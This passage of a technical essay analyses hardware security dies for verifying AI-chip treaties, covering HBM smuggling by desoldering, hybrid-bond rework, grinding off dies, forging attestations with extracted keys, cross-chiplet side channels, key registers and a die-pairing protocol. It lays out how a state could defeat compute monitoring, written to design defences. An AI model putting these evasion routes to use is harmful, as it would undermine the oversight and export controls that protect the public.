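The industry's practices suggest that late repair is unattractive, at least commercially. In the same Semiconductor Engineering article, Alan Liao of FormFactor, which makes test equipment, says the memory chips, the finished stack, the interposer and the processor each need testing. He asks who takes responsibility if the whole package fails, when three companies may have supplied the parts. That question would matter much less if a packaging house could replace the bad die cheaply.

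Losses at each stage also compound. If an attacker succeeded 90 per cent of the time at each of five stages (exposing the die, removing it, cleaning the pads, joining the new die and refilling the gap), only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the packages would work at the end. With a 99 per cent success rate at each stage, 95 per cent would work. Nobody outside the trade can say where in that range, or how far below it, a determined state's results would fall, though they would improve with practice.

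### The memory-recovery claim

One business reportedly removes dies from packages in quantity. American export rules issued in December 2024 bar companies from selling HBM on its own to China. But if the memory shares a package with a processor, the sale's legality generally depends on the processor's performance, so a weak processor with excellent memory attached can be sold there legally.

In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that companies were exploiting this. By their account, Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied memory to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, which had a packaging firm mount it beside a cheap processor. Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could recover the memory by desoldering it.

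They stated the trade as fact but were less certain about how the memory was removed. They wrote that they "think" the companies used techniques to make extraction very easy, such as very weak solder that melts at a low temperature. They added that the memory was packaged only "in the loosest way possible". They cited a jump in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls began, which is relevant to whether the trade existed but not to what solder was used.

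Faraday denied breaking export rules. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times*, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." Faraday had an obvious interest in saying so, but an engineer could honestly believe something close to it about memory that a packaging house had attached in the normal way, with proper solder and underfill. SemiAnalysis claimed that this memory had not been attached that way.

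By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, believed that this flow had stopped, because the revenue figures had returned to normal. The following month, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. This finding doesn't show that the memory was desoldered, because Huawei had a much simpler source in Samsung's direct supply. Patel and colleagues put China's total supply at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung had provided 11.4 million directly, 7 million of them in the month before the ban took full effect. All other suppliers and routes together provided at most 1.6 million, only part of which could be desoldered memory.

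Stronger support came in November 2026 from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises its account. A smuggler's design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre operator to want, and packaging companies in Asia attach high-end memory to them. Once the packages reach mainland China, workshops heat them until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp. TechRadar, citing the *Seoul Economic Daily*, also describes high failure rates. But a single stack now sells for about $4,000, so the traders can absorb the losses.

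If this is accurate, Wang's "impossible" was too strong, but the accounts have serious gaps. Stan notes that her publication had not verified the report, and TechRadar objects that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or failure rates. The summaries also omit what kind of solder holds the memory on and whether there is underfill beneath it.

*The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, mentions that brokers also sell chips taken from old Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia does not design its packages to be taken apart. This would be the most important detail here if it were clearer, but the summary does not specify whether the chips are HBM stacks or simpler parts from the circuit board, how they were removed, or how many still worked.

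### Why package design decides the question

If the smuggling reports are accurate, workshops remove the memory in working order and discard everything else. A state trying to replace the security die could break the original, but it would have to keep the compute die, the memory and the interposer intact. The reports don't suggest that anyone has run one of the decoy processors after its memory was removed, or had any reason to try.

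The memory stacks recovered from decoy packages are somewhat better evidence about transplants. Memory at $4,000 a stack is only worth buying if it can be soldered into a new accelerator, so at least some stacks presumably survive both removal and a second attachment. A state could likewise mount a recovered security die on a new, purpose-built carrier to avoid having to fit it into a crowded package. But it would first have to get the die out of a package designed to hold it in place, and the decoy packages, if SemiAnalysis is right about them, were not designed to do that.

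The claim does show how much the packager controls. The same type of memory stack could be easy to lift from one package and nearly impossible to lift from another, depending on the solder and the resin. The American rules already depend on this distinction to some extent. TechRadar explains that they still restrict HBM that is "permanently affixed" to a logic die serving only as a control interface. It also reports a February 2026 proposal that regulators issue warnings about packages whose memory is easy to remove. Under a treaty, the designers of a security die would want a package that makes removal hard, with strong underfill under the die and as many essential joints as possible.

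A state that controls the assembly plant could also make the genuine security die easier to remove later by having it attached with weak solder and little or no underfill. The die would produce valid signatures, the register would be correct and the package would pass its factory tests. Years later, the state could lift the die off with far less risk to the memory and compute die beside it. Monitors who only checked that the right die went into the right package would miss this. They would also have to check the solder and underfill, either on the assembly line or by cutting open randomly chosen finished packages.

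## Is a hybrid bond irreversible?

A hybrid bond has no solder that an attacker could melt to free the die. The assembler can still separate two dies for some days after pressing them together. Once it has heated them to finish the joint, however, nobody appears to have published a way to separate them that leaves both working. A hybrid-bonded security die is therefore very hard to replace, but this gives it limited protection because several attacks leave the die in place.

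### How the bond forms

Insulator makes up more than 75 per cent of the joint's area in a typical hybrid-bonded wafer, and copper pads make up the rest (Nagano, 2022). *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026), a white paper from the equipment maker EV Group, traces this design to a manufacturing problem. Earlier stacks were joined only at the metal pads, which usually covered less than 10 to 15 per cent of the wafer, and many broke when manufacturers ground one side thin. Engineers filled the space between the pads with a rigid insulator that also bonds, and the new joint survived grinding. The bond is permanent because that suits manufacturing, not because it was designed to keep attackers out.

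The manufacturer first polishes both surfaces until their roughness is below half a nanometre, about the width of a couple of atoms. This leaves the copper pads 3 to 5 nanometres lower than the insulator around them. A plasma (an electrically charged gas) then prepares the surfaces chemically. When a machine presses them together at a single point, the bond spreads outwards by itself and pushes the air out.

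At this stage the two sides hold together by weak attraction, helped by a film of water a few molecules thick. Even polished surfaces have peaks, and at first only the peaks touch. In *Direct Bonding Mechanism*, a lecture from the French research institute CEA-Leti, Fournel (2023) puts the area in real contact at about 1 per cent.

Heating the dies to a few hundred degrees for an hour or two makes the joint permanent. Silicon atoms on each surface carry a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom), and groups facing each other across the joint can react:

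Si–OH + HO–Si ⇌ Si–O–Si + H₂O

This leaves one oxygen atom bridging the two dies, in the same kind of link that holds glass together, and releases a molecule of water. The groups must be close together to react, and *Exploring Chemical Catalytic Mechanisms for Enhancing Bonding Energy* (2025), from CEA-Leti and the wafer maker Soitec, argues that bringing them that close is the slow step. On this account, water trapped in the joint softens the surface peaks so that they flatten, which brings more of the two surfaces close enough to react.

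The copper joins during the same heating because it expands more than the insulator. Pleschke and Dragoi give a rule of thumb that copper expands by 1 nanometre per micrometre of thickness for every 50 °C of heating. A pad 1 micrometre thick would therefore rise 5 nanometres when heated by 250 °C, enough to close its recess and meet the pad opposite.

Hybrid bonding may leave little trace of the original boundary between the two surfaces. *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process* (2026) found no voids or damage at a heated oxide joint under an electron microscope. The joint also added less thermal resistance than an extra 10 nanometres of material would.

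### Bond energy before and after heating

Engineers express a bond's strength as the energy needed to pull apart each square metre of it. They usually measure this by pushing a thin blade into the edge of the joint and recording how far the crack runs ahead of the blade. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared camera can image the crack through the wafer.

Before heating, bond energy varies widely with how the laboratory prepared the surfaces. In the CEA-Leti and Soitec experiments, some plasma-treated oxide wafers started at about 0.1 joules per square metre and reached 1.1 after two months at room temperature. Onishi, Kitagawa and colleagues, in *Temporary Direct Bonding by Low Temperature Deposited SiO2 for Chiplet Applications*, measured 2.21 joules per square metre on ordinary oxide that they had not heated after bonding. Heating raised that oxide's bond energy further,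 but it levelled off from about 250 °C.

*A Novel, Automated Measurement and Analysis Technique for Bonding Energy* (Tuchman, Hoshino and colleagues, 2024) reports an average bonding energy of 3.31 joules per square metre for heated oxide wafers, tested over eight months at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. This figure divides the energy between the two new surfaces, so the total energy needed to separate the wafers is twice that, or about 6.6. In the same study, bonds that had been heated to less than 200 °C weakened rapidly. Nagano reports about 2.2 joules per square metre for silicon carbonitride, another insulator that manufacturers use, after fairly gentle heating. Because surfaces and conventions differ, the safest comparisons are within one laboratory's results, which show the energy rising with heating.

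Even at 6.6 joules per square metre, the largest of these values, separating a die 5 mm square takes only about 0.17 millijoules, roughly the energy needed to lift a grain of rice 80 centimetres. An attacker can easily supply that much, but keeping the crack in the joint is harder. A crack that starts in the joint will tend to stay there if the joint is weaker than everything around it. Once the joint is about as tough as the surrounding material, the crack can turn into either die, where the delicate wiring layers lie just next to the joint.

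### The assembler's window

Manufacturers have long made use of the fact that the bond is weaker before heating. Onishi and colleagues mention that plants commonly pull bonded but unheated oxide wafers apart, for example after a trial run to check alignment. Removing single dies this way, without damaging the surface underneath, is newer.

Adeia, which licenses hybrid-bonding technology to chipmakers, has described two ways of removing a hybrid-bonded die: prising it off with a thin blade or pulling it off by its back. Rajan Gangadharan, an Adeia engineer, was due to present the work at the Electronic Components and Technology Conference on 29 May 2026, according to Adeia's programme. The company says both methods work across a wide range of die sizes and thicknesses without damaging the die or what is beneath it. An assembler has up to seven days at room temperature, or a month or more in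 cold storage, before the bond becomes too strong to undo this way. After a new die is fitted, about 95 to 100 per cent of the reworked structures pass electrical tests, much the same as after a first bonding.

The time limit makes physical sense because the bond keeps strengthening in storage. *Low temperature wafer direct bonding* (Tong, Cha and colleagues, 1994) reports pronounced strengthening over 10 to 400 hours of storage at anywhere from room temperature to 150 °C. The yields are also believable, since 3D InCites' *IFTLE 562* (2023) reports that Adeia's earlier test dies, 8 by 12 mm, all had electrical yields above 90 per cent when bonded for the first time.

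But Adeia does not say in its summary what the reworked test structures were or how many it tried, and good yields on simple test dies might not carry over to a finished security die on an expensive compute die. The company also has a commercial reason to make hybrid bonding look easy to rework, because chipmakers worry about having to scrap a whole stack for one bad die. Its statement that dies cannot be separated without damage after the final heating is more persuasive because it goes against that commercial interest.

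A patent document, *Procedure to Enable Die Rework for Hybrid Bonding*, also describes a way to replace dies before the bond forms. A temporary coating holds the dies in place but prevents them from bonding. The assembler inspects them, replaces any bad ones, and only then heats the assembly to drive off the coating and form the bond.

The owner of a finished accelerator cannot use either method. The copper pads normally join only during the final heating, so a working accelerator is past the stage where Adeia's process could help.

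A state that controls the assembly plant could remove a genuine die before the final heating, but bonding a counterfeit in the first place would usually be simpler unless foreign monitors were watching the genuine dies being placed. If the monitors recorded each placement and then left, the plant could remove the die that evening, bond a counterfeit and heat that instead. With cold storage, it could wait several weeks to make the swap. To prevent this, the monitors would have to stay until the final heating was finished, or seal the unheated wafers whenever they left.

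### Can anyone undo a heated bond?

Three kinds of published result count against calling the heated bond irreversible.

The first is the strength test, in which Tuchman and colleagues pushed blades into fully heated joints and opened them at least part of the way. They also tested a hybrid-bonded sample with copper pads half a micrometre wide. A heated bond can therefore be opened, but they were measuring its strength and had no need to save either side. They did not report whether circuits next to the crack would still have worked.

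Water may also weaken the joint by reversing the reaction that forms the bond. A water molecule can react with a strained Si–O–Si link and turn it back into two hydroxyl groups. Tabata, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *SiO2-SiO2 die-to-wafer direct bonding interface weakening*, found that heated bonds between dies and wafers unexpectedly lost strength when stored in humid air. They attribute this to water diffusing through the joint and attacking the points of contact. *Edge Water Penetration in Direct Bonding Interface* shows that water can enter a bonded pair from its edge. Small dies are more exposed than whole wafers because the water has a shorter distance to travel.

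This is a real weakness, but it does not amount to a method of replacing a die. Tabata and colleagues reported a loss of bond strength and did not claim to have removed dies intact or fitted new ones. They studied oxide joints, whereas a hybrid bond also has fused copper pads, which hold at least as firmly as the oxide. In a finished package, moulding compound would often cover the edges as well. Anyone relying on the bond for a treaty would still want tests on the actual joint after years of damp storage, because manufacturers normally test whether a joint survives ordinary use, and a patient attacker might expose it to other conditions.

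Finally, some oxide bonds are designed to stay weak after heating. Onishi and colleagues deposited an oxide that absorbs moisture from the air. When they heated the bonded pair, the moisture came out and opened gaps along the joint. On bonded dies they measured a bond energy of about 1.92 joules per square metre after heating, less than the 2.21 for ordinary oxide before heating. They intend the material for temporary carriers, which hold dies in position during manufacture and must then release them.

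A dishonest assembly plant might look for a similar way to weaken a hybrid bond, though this would be riskier than attaching a soldered die with weak solder. The gaps that weaken the joint could also break connections between the copper pads. The samples in this work had no copper pads, so they could not show whether this happens. Onishi and colleagues saw the gaps with an acoustic microscope, which images the inside of a part with sound, so an inspector with the same instrument might see them too. A subtler kind of weak bond may be possible, but none of this work demonstrates one in a functioning stack.

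### Grinding the die away

An attacker who doesn't need the old security die can grind it off. Plants already grind off unwanted silicon. Onishi and colleagues note that when a plant bonds dies to a carrier wafer with an ordinary permanent bond, it must later grind the carrier off.

An accelerator can also still run after engineers cut into its silicon. Ahmad and colleagues describe how Microsoft etched cooling channels into the processor of an Nvidia GH200, which then ran benchmarks repeatedly for three weeks and ran continuously for another week. TSMC formed tiny cooling pillars on the backs of dies it had already mounted on an interposer, although those dies were heaters built for the test. Both companies worked on the back of the die, where there is spare silicon between the surface and the circuits, and neither had to bond another die to it afterwards.

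An attacker grinding off a security die has to stop much closer to the compute die's wiring, which begins just below the joint. Grinding slightly too deep could ruin that wiring. Stopping slightly early leaves an uneven layer of copper and insulator from the old die. That may be good enough if the attacker only wants the accelerator to run without its monitor, provided the design has no interlock.

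To bond a new die in the same way, the attacker has to restore the surface to its original standard, smooth to half a nanometre and with every pad recessed by the same few nanometres. Factories do this on whole, flat wafers, before other parts surround the surface. The attacker would have to do it on a small patch surrounded by memory and resin, in a finished package that bends.

Dust would be a serious problem too. Fournel shows results in which a particle half a micrometre high kept two wafers apart over an average radius of 3.4 mm, and a particle 1 micrometre high kept them apart over 5.4 mm. A thin die bends more easily than a wafer, so the unbonded patch beneath it should be smaller, but a single speck could still disconnect a large part of a 5 mm die, and grinding produces enormous numbers of specks. No published work appears to show anyone rebuilding a surface in a finished package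 well enough to bond a new die to it.

The attacker could attach the counterfeit with solder instead of a hybrid bond. Adeia gives 20 to 35 micrometres as the practical limit for micro-bump spacing, while hybrid bonds can go below 1 micrometre. At a spacing of 1 micrometre, a full grid under a die 5 mm square has 25 million pads, compared with about 15,600 at the 40-micrometre spacing of MediaTek's package. Solder could not reproduce all 25 million connections. But as with micro-bumps, a counterfeit that only signs false reports needs few of them, and the attacker could try to build larger pads just for those. The density of the joint is therefore a strong defence only in a design with an interlock.

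A security die is much better protected under the compute die than on top of it. Removing the cooler exposes the back of a die on top, but to reach one underneath, an attacker would have to go through the compute die or lift off the whole stack. AMD's MI455X already has its compute dies on top, so a security function in the lower layer would fit a known way of building accelerators, though it might be harder to audit among the manufacturer's own circuits.

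### Replacing the whole stack

Adeia says that manufacturers who find a defect after the final heating usually discard the entire assembly. An attacker could likewise discard the bonded pair, removing it as one piece and soldering in a fresh compute die with a counterfeit security die already bonded to it. The attacker would not have to touch the hybrid bond, but the joints under the stack would probably be micro-bumps, which are difficult to rework.

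Replacing the stack uses up a spare compute die for each accelerator rebuilt, so it only helps a state that has spares. It doesn't increase the number of compute dies the state can use. The state could instead put its spares into its own accelerators without a security die, and would do better to hide those accelerators than to rebuild ones that inspectors know about. Replacing the stack might make sense if the state was short of memory or interposers.

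A transplant needs both the security die and the compute die in working order, but the attacker has to grind away one to try to save the other. Pooling parts from several accelerators doesn't help, because each security die the attacker destroys leaves one registered accelerator with no security die to respond for it. Among the attacks that involve taking the die off, a permanent bond helps the inspector most against transplants.

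### Defeating the die without replacing it

The evidence on hybrid bonding supports the claim that nobody can replace the security die, but not the much stronger claim that nobody can defeat it. An overt adversary can leave the die bonded in place and try to disable it. If the accelerator will run without the die's authorization, the strength of the bond doesn't matter. A relay also leaves the bond intact, because the state moves the whole registered package.

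Hybrid bonding does make it harder to leave the security die in place and tamper with the readings it takes from the compute die. If those readings come directly through the bonded pads, the signals travel a few micrometres inside the joint, where an attacker can't easily cut or alter them, whereas signals between side-by-side dies have to cross an interposer. But the bond doesn't protect information that the security die might need from outside the stack, such as network traffic, or the power that the state supplies. The payment-card thieves also kept the genuine chip and interfered with what passed in and out of it.

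The bond also doesn't stop an attacker from studying the die in place. The infrared light that researchers use to watch a crack through a wafer can also reveal circuits through the back of a die, which is accessible if the die is at the top of the stack. If the state managed to read the device key this way, it could sign false reports on an ordinary computer while leaving the genuine die in the package for inspectors to find.

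## What would a counterfeit need in order to forge attestations?

To forge attestations, a counterfeit needs a secret key whose matching public key is in the inspector's register. A state with such a key may not need a counterfeit die, unless the design has an interlock and something has to carry the accelerator's data in the original die's place.

### Function and identity

To forge a die's attestations, a counterfeit would need that die's device key, which gives the die its identity. Because the design is public, a state with access to a chip factory could make working copies of the die, but they would lack the key. A perfect copy of die 4117's circuits would behave like the original in almost any test, yet it could not answer a challenge as die 4117.

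Publishing the design does not make the key easier to calculate. In elliptic-curve signatures, a common kind, the device key *k* is a random number of about 256 bits, and the public key is

*P* = *kG*,

where *G* is a published point on a curve and *kG* means *G* added to itself *k* times under a special rule. A die can compute *P* from *k* in a fraction of a second. Working back from *P* to *k* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best methods known for ordinary computers. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 10 trillion years. A large enough quantum computer could do it far faster, and a public register would then expose every key in it, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer the guarantee processor to use quantum-secure cryptography.

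An open design helps a thief in one way, by showing where on the die to look for the key. But keeping the design secret would not hide this from the states that matter. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar point about overseeing production: the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway.

### Routes to an accepted signature

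The most direct way to forge attestations is to extract the key from a die. If every die has its own key, the state has to repeat the extraction for each device.

The state could instead target the chipmaker that certifies the keys. Chipmakers usually sign a certificate for each device's public key, as they do for TPMs. A state that obtained the maker's signing key could issue valid certificates for as many counterfeit dies as it liked. The maker may also hold the device keys themselves. According to *TEE Anchor*, the makers of today's confidential-computing processors know either the key each processor uses to sign its reports or the secret from which that key is derived. A thief who copied these keys or secrets could impersonate every device they belong to.

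The key that approves software updates would be just as valuable. If inspectors trust any software approved with that key, the state could use the key to approve a false update, and every genuine die that accepted it would report falsely. Petrie and Aarne want updates to need approval from several parties, in which case one stolen key would not be enough.

A state could also get a false die's public key into the register at enrolment, when the genuine keys are added. Each false entry works for only one device, but a corrupt enrolment station could add hundreds of entries.

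Finally, many dies might share a key, perhaps to simplify manufacturing or administration. Stealing the key from one die then compromises all of them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this danger on Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential contracts. Its validating machines all share one master key, which the researchers obtained through a single machine.

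Giving each die its own key doesn't fully solve this problem if the dies share a flaw. TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* reports that security researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, recovered root keys from a switched-off phone through a weakness affecting about a quarter of Android phones. An attacker still has to connect to each phone, but doesn't have to discover the weakness again. Identical security dies would be similarly exposed, and a flaw in the silicon might be impossible to patch.

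### Where the die keeps its key

Extracting a key is easier if the attacker can take it from a die that is switched off. Unless the die has a battery, its own defences don't work without power, so the attacker can work slowly.

| Storage | With the power off | Only in use | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | The key, as a permanent pattern in the silicon | Copies in registers and on internal wires | Locks that stop software reading the fuses; the difficulty of seeing the pattern |
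| Memory | The key, as stored charge, or for as long as a battery keeps the memory alive | Copies in registers and on internal wires | Erasure when sensors detect tampering; encryption under another key |
| PUF | No stored key, only manufacturing variation and usually some correction data | The measurements, and the key rebuilt from them | No key to find by scanning an idle die; damage to the measured structure can destroy the key |

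Fuses are tiny links that the factory either breaks or leaves intact to record ones and zeros. They are cheap and need no battery, but their pattern stays in the silicon for as long as the die exists. Memory is easier to erase, but that helps only if something detects the attack in time. Encrypting the memory also helps, but the die must then store the encryption key somewhere, and that key needs protection too.

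With a PUF, the die rebuilds its key for each use. One common kind uses ordinary memory cells, each of which tends to settle at either 0 or 1 on power-up because its transistors differ slightly. Some cells don't settle at the same value every time, so the die also stores correction data. A good design keeps this data from revealing the key.

The protection ends when the die uses the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that the secret then travels along internal wires and sits in hardware registers, where an attacker with the right laboratory equipment might read it. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, so the die need not expose the same one repeatedly. But they note that a die that encrypts its stored data needs the same key again to decrypt it. The die would also have to reuse its signing key if the register lists only one public key for each die.

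One proposal is to build the PUF into the secure enclosure, so that nobody can reach the wires and registers without first destroying the structure that produces the key. This needs no battery. However, deriving the key might take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure might still need active sensors.

### Keys that researchers have extracted

In 2025 researchers more than once obtained the keys that Intel's confidential-computing processors use to sign attestations. The WireTap attack extracted one with about $1,000 of equipment, according to the test-instrument maker Keysight (2025), and took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM, a separate attack, used a device that cost less than $50 to build and extracted secrets from protected memory. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues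 spent under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from newer Intel servers that the company's checks still rated as fully trusted.

With a stolen Intel key, researchers could sign reports for work that ran without any protection. They also relayed a different computer's Nvidia attestation and passed it off as their own. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) still excluded physical attacks from the company's threat model. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another physical attack, which feeds out-of-date data back to protected programs.

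None of this transfers directly to a security die, which could keep its key on its own silicon. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's attestation keys instead sit in the server's main memory, in separate chips that the owner can easily reach. Still, a high estimate for the cost of attacking a security die might not last. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000, about 170 times what Chuang and colleagues needed.

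Keeping the secret on the chip did not prevent forgery on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to obtain the root secret held in the processor's fuses, and could then forge valid attestation reports for any version of its firmware. They demonstrated this only on the first generation of processors with that form of attestation, but it shows that a state might extract a key without the delicate physical work that packaging makes hard.

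Purpose-built security hardware has a better record. Petrie and Aarne mention a published attack that extracted a key from an older IBM cryptographic coprocessor. They knew of no public break of the four devices that then held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware, but they thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

### Could a neighbouring die observe the key?

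A security die shares its package with other dies, some of which the state may have designed or made. In *Spying Across Chiplets* (May 2026), Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues reported recovering a secret from one die using signals picked up on a nearby die.

They did this only in simulation. The target was a small test circuit with an 8-bit key, which has only 256 possible values. Their model also simplified the materials and power wiring, and left out the capacitors that might smooth a real die's power supply and suppress such signals. They conclude only that some signal can leak across, and advise caution about how strong or clear it would be. The observing die also needed a suitable structure to pick up the signal and electronics to record it. The general idea has some experimental support, because earlier researchers they cite had used one chip to sense the activity of another on the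 same circuit board.

This attack would be particularly useful to a covert adversary if it worked in a real accelerator. The observing die would belong in the package, so checking seals and enclosures would reveal nothing wrong. The state would have to design that die only once, and could then collect a different genuine key from each package. For now, this possibility is a reason to audit the neighbouring dies and shield the security die, but it isn't evidence that anyone can take a full-length key this way.

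### Making and registering keys

The security die can generate its own key from a random number generator on the die and send out only the public half, so the issuer never has the secret half and can't leak it. Monitors would record the public key beside the die's number, then send a challenge to confirm that the die holds the matching secret. This also protects the owner, because an issuer that kept copies of the secret keys could sign false reports in the state's name and accuse the state of cheating.

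The random number generator then becomes a target. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. A state that hid a comparable weakness in the security die's generator might be able to work out every device key without touching a die. International auditors would have to examine the generator's small circuit at least as carefully as the rest of the die.

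A register of real dies' public keys limits the damage from a stolen issuer key. A counterfeiter could use the stolen key to sign a valid certificate for an invented die, but that die's public key would not be on the register. Chuang and colleagues mention a similar defence for servers, in which users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. Petrie and Aarne propose that each monitoring government publish its own table of keys. A false entry would then have to appear in every table to escape notice.

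Monitors could still enrol a false die if they believed it was genuine. Aarne and Petrie want a different party from the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor. They would also subject a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, to extensive testing and detailed imaging. If *n* false dies are among them, and the tests always recognise a false die, the chance of catching at least one is

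1 − 0.999ⁿ.

They calculate a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one false die if there are 1,000 of them. The chance is only about 10 per cent for 100 false dies, and it reaches 95 per cent at around 3,000. Sampling at this rate is therefore a weak check on a state that wants a few dozen.

They also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, so that a state that had corrupted a batch could not arrange to get it. This works against states that buy from a common supply, but does little against one that makes its own accelerators.

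Another suggestion is to fit two security processors, each made by a different bloc, and require their outputs to match. If both had to sign, a forger would need two keys for each accelerator, including one from a die made by the rival bloc.

### One extracted key in 1,000 counterfeits

Suppose the state extracts die 4117's key, copies it into 1,000 counterfeits and fits one to each of 1,000 declared accelerators. If the inspector checks only that each signature comes from *some* registered die, that one key is enough for all 1,000 reports to pass.

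If the register ties each key to one numbered die in one declared accelerator, a state that copies die 4117's key into 1,000 counterfeits can produce at most one valid report. The inspector sends a separate challenge to each of the 1,000 accelerators and expects each answer to come from a different die. A counterfeit with 4117's key can't pass as die 4118, because its signature doesn't match 4118's public key. If it answers as 4117, it passes only in the accelerator where 4117 belongs. To cover all 1,000 accelerators, the state needs 1,000 keys.

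The inspector would also see the same identity appear in several places. The state could have copied the key or relayed several challenges to one genuine die, but neither has an innocent explanation under a treaty that allows each die only one location.

Inspectors can detect a duplicated key only if they compare records. If five governments inspected different sites and kept separate lists of which die was where, the inspected state could declare die 4117 once on each list. Every list would look correct, and one key would cover five accelerators. A single register of dies and locations prevents that. Duplicates would be harder to notice if dies were allowed to sign without revealing their numbers, perhaps to hide the layout of a data centre.

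Copies could also be used to read encrypted data. In Petrie and Aarne's design, accelerators encrypt the data they exchange so that only named partners can read it, which could keep a training run within an agreed number of chips. All 1,000 counterfeits could read anything that genuine accelerators encrypted for die 4117. The state could leave those counterfeits undeclared, so they would never send the inspector a duplicate report. Catching them would require finding the hardware or noticing that the supposed die 4117 was handling far more work than one accelerator could.

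### Revoking a stolen key

Once inspectors know about a stolen key, they can mark it as revoked and reject anything signed with it. *TEE Anchor* lets an organisation publish its own list of revoked machines without waiting for the chipmaker to act, and checking the list added less than a millisecond in its tests.

Deciding who may revoke a key is harder. A government that could do it alone could make a rival's compliant accelerators appear to be in breach, but if every party had to agree, the cheating state could refuse. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that jointly keeps a signed list of processors and their locations, requires a majority vote to add a machine. Its list is append-only, so members can't quietly rewrite old entries. A treaty body could adopt similar rules for revocations, although a state with few allies might not accept being outvoted.

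Revocation also can't show which earlier reports were forged, since forged signatures pass the same checks as genuine ones. It leaves the accelerator without a usable security die, which is tolerable for one accelerator. But if a flaw exposed the whole fleet's keys, revoking them all would end the monitoring that the treaty depends on, so the dies would need some way to obtain new keys.

AMD's processors have such a mechanism, which Shen and Qin describe. The processor derives a different secret for each firmware version by putting its root secret *R* through a one-way function *H* repeatedly. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

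*s*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*R*),

which means that the processor applies *H* 255 − *v* times. Version 10 takes 245 applications and version 11 takes 244. Somebody who steals the version 10 secret can apply *H* once more to get version 9, but can't reverse it to get version 11. Updating the firmware therefore gives the processor a key that the thief doesn't have, and the register would need to list the new public key.

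But Shen and Qin obtained *R*, from which an attacker can calculate the secret for every version, including those AMD has not yet released. If a state obtained the root secret of a security die built this way, no update could make the die trustworthy again, and the inspectors would have to remove it from the register permanently.

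## Can the dies be made to refuse a substitute?

An assembler could pair the two dies, so that each permanently records the other's cryptographic identity and will not work with any other die. Pairing would stop a transplant or a counterfeit that lacks the device key, but not a counterfeit with an extracted key or a relay that moves the whole package. It also relies heavily on the compute die, which the state under inspection may have designed.

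### A pairing protocol

Pairing requires the compute die to have a key pair of its own. Call its secret key *k*₁ and its public key *P*₁, and call the security die's *k*₂ and *P*₂. Each die generates its own keys internally. At assembly:

1. The assembler reads both public keys and puts each through a hash function *H*, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint.
2. The assembler burns *H*(*P*₂) into fuses in the compute die and *H*(*P*₁) into fuses in the security die, then locks the fuses against further writing.
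3. Monitors enter *P*₁ and *P*₂ in the register as a pair.

At every start-up:

1. Each die picks a fresh random number (*N*₁ or *N*₂) and a temporary secret (*t*₁ or *t*₂). It sends the other die its random number, its public key and a temporary public key, *T*₁ = *t*₁*G* or *T*₂ = *t*₂*G*, where *G* is the published curve point used for signatures.
2. Each die hashes the public key it has received and compares the result with its fuses. If they differ, it stops.
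3. Each die signs a message containing *N*₁, *N*₂, *P*₁, *P*₂, *T*₁ and *T*₂, plus a label that marks which die is signing.
4. Each die checks the other's signature and stops if it is wrong.
5. Both dies calculate the same secret, because *t*₁*T*₂ = *t*₂*T*₁ = *t*₁*t*₂*G*, and derive a session key from it: *K* = *H*(*t*₁*t*₂*G*, *N*₁, *N*₂).
6. Every later message between them carries a counter and a tag, a short code that only a holder of *K* can compute.

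The random numbers stop an attacker from replaying an old start-up, and signing both identities stops them from presenting a signature meant for one partner to another. If the dies did not sign the temporary keys, an attacker on the wires between them could replace those keys with their own and share a session key with each die. Without a session key, an attacker could let the genuine security die pass the start-up check and then take over the wires.

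The fuses would be hard to rewrite even if the lock failed, because blowing more fuses turns 0s into 1s but never the reverse. A typical hash has about 128 ones, and a counterfeit's hash would need a 1 in each of those places, which happens by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ tries.

Because pairing is permanent, an owner whose security die fails loses the accelerator too. Manufacturers would like a command that lets a technician pair a replacement. But a state that gained the authority to issue that command could pair a counterfeit.

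### What current standards provide

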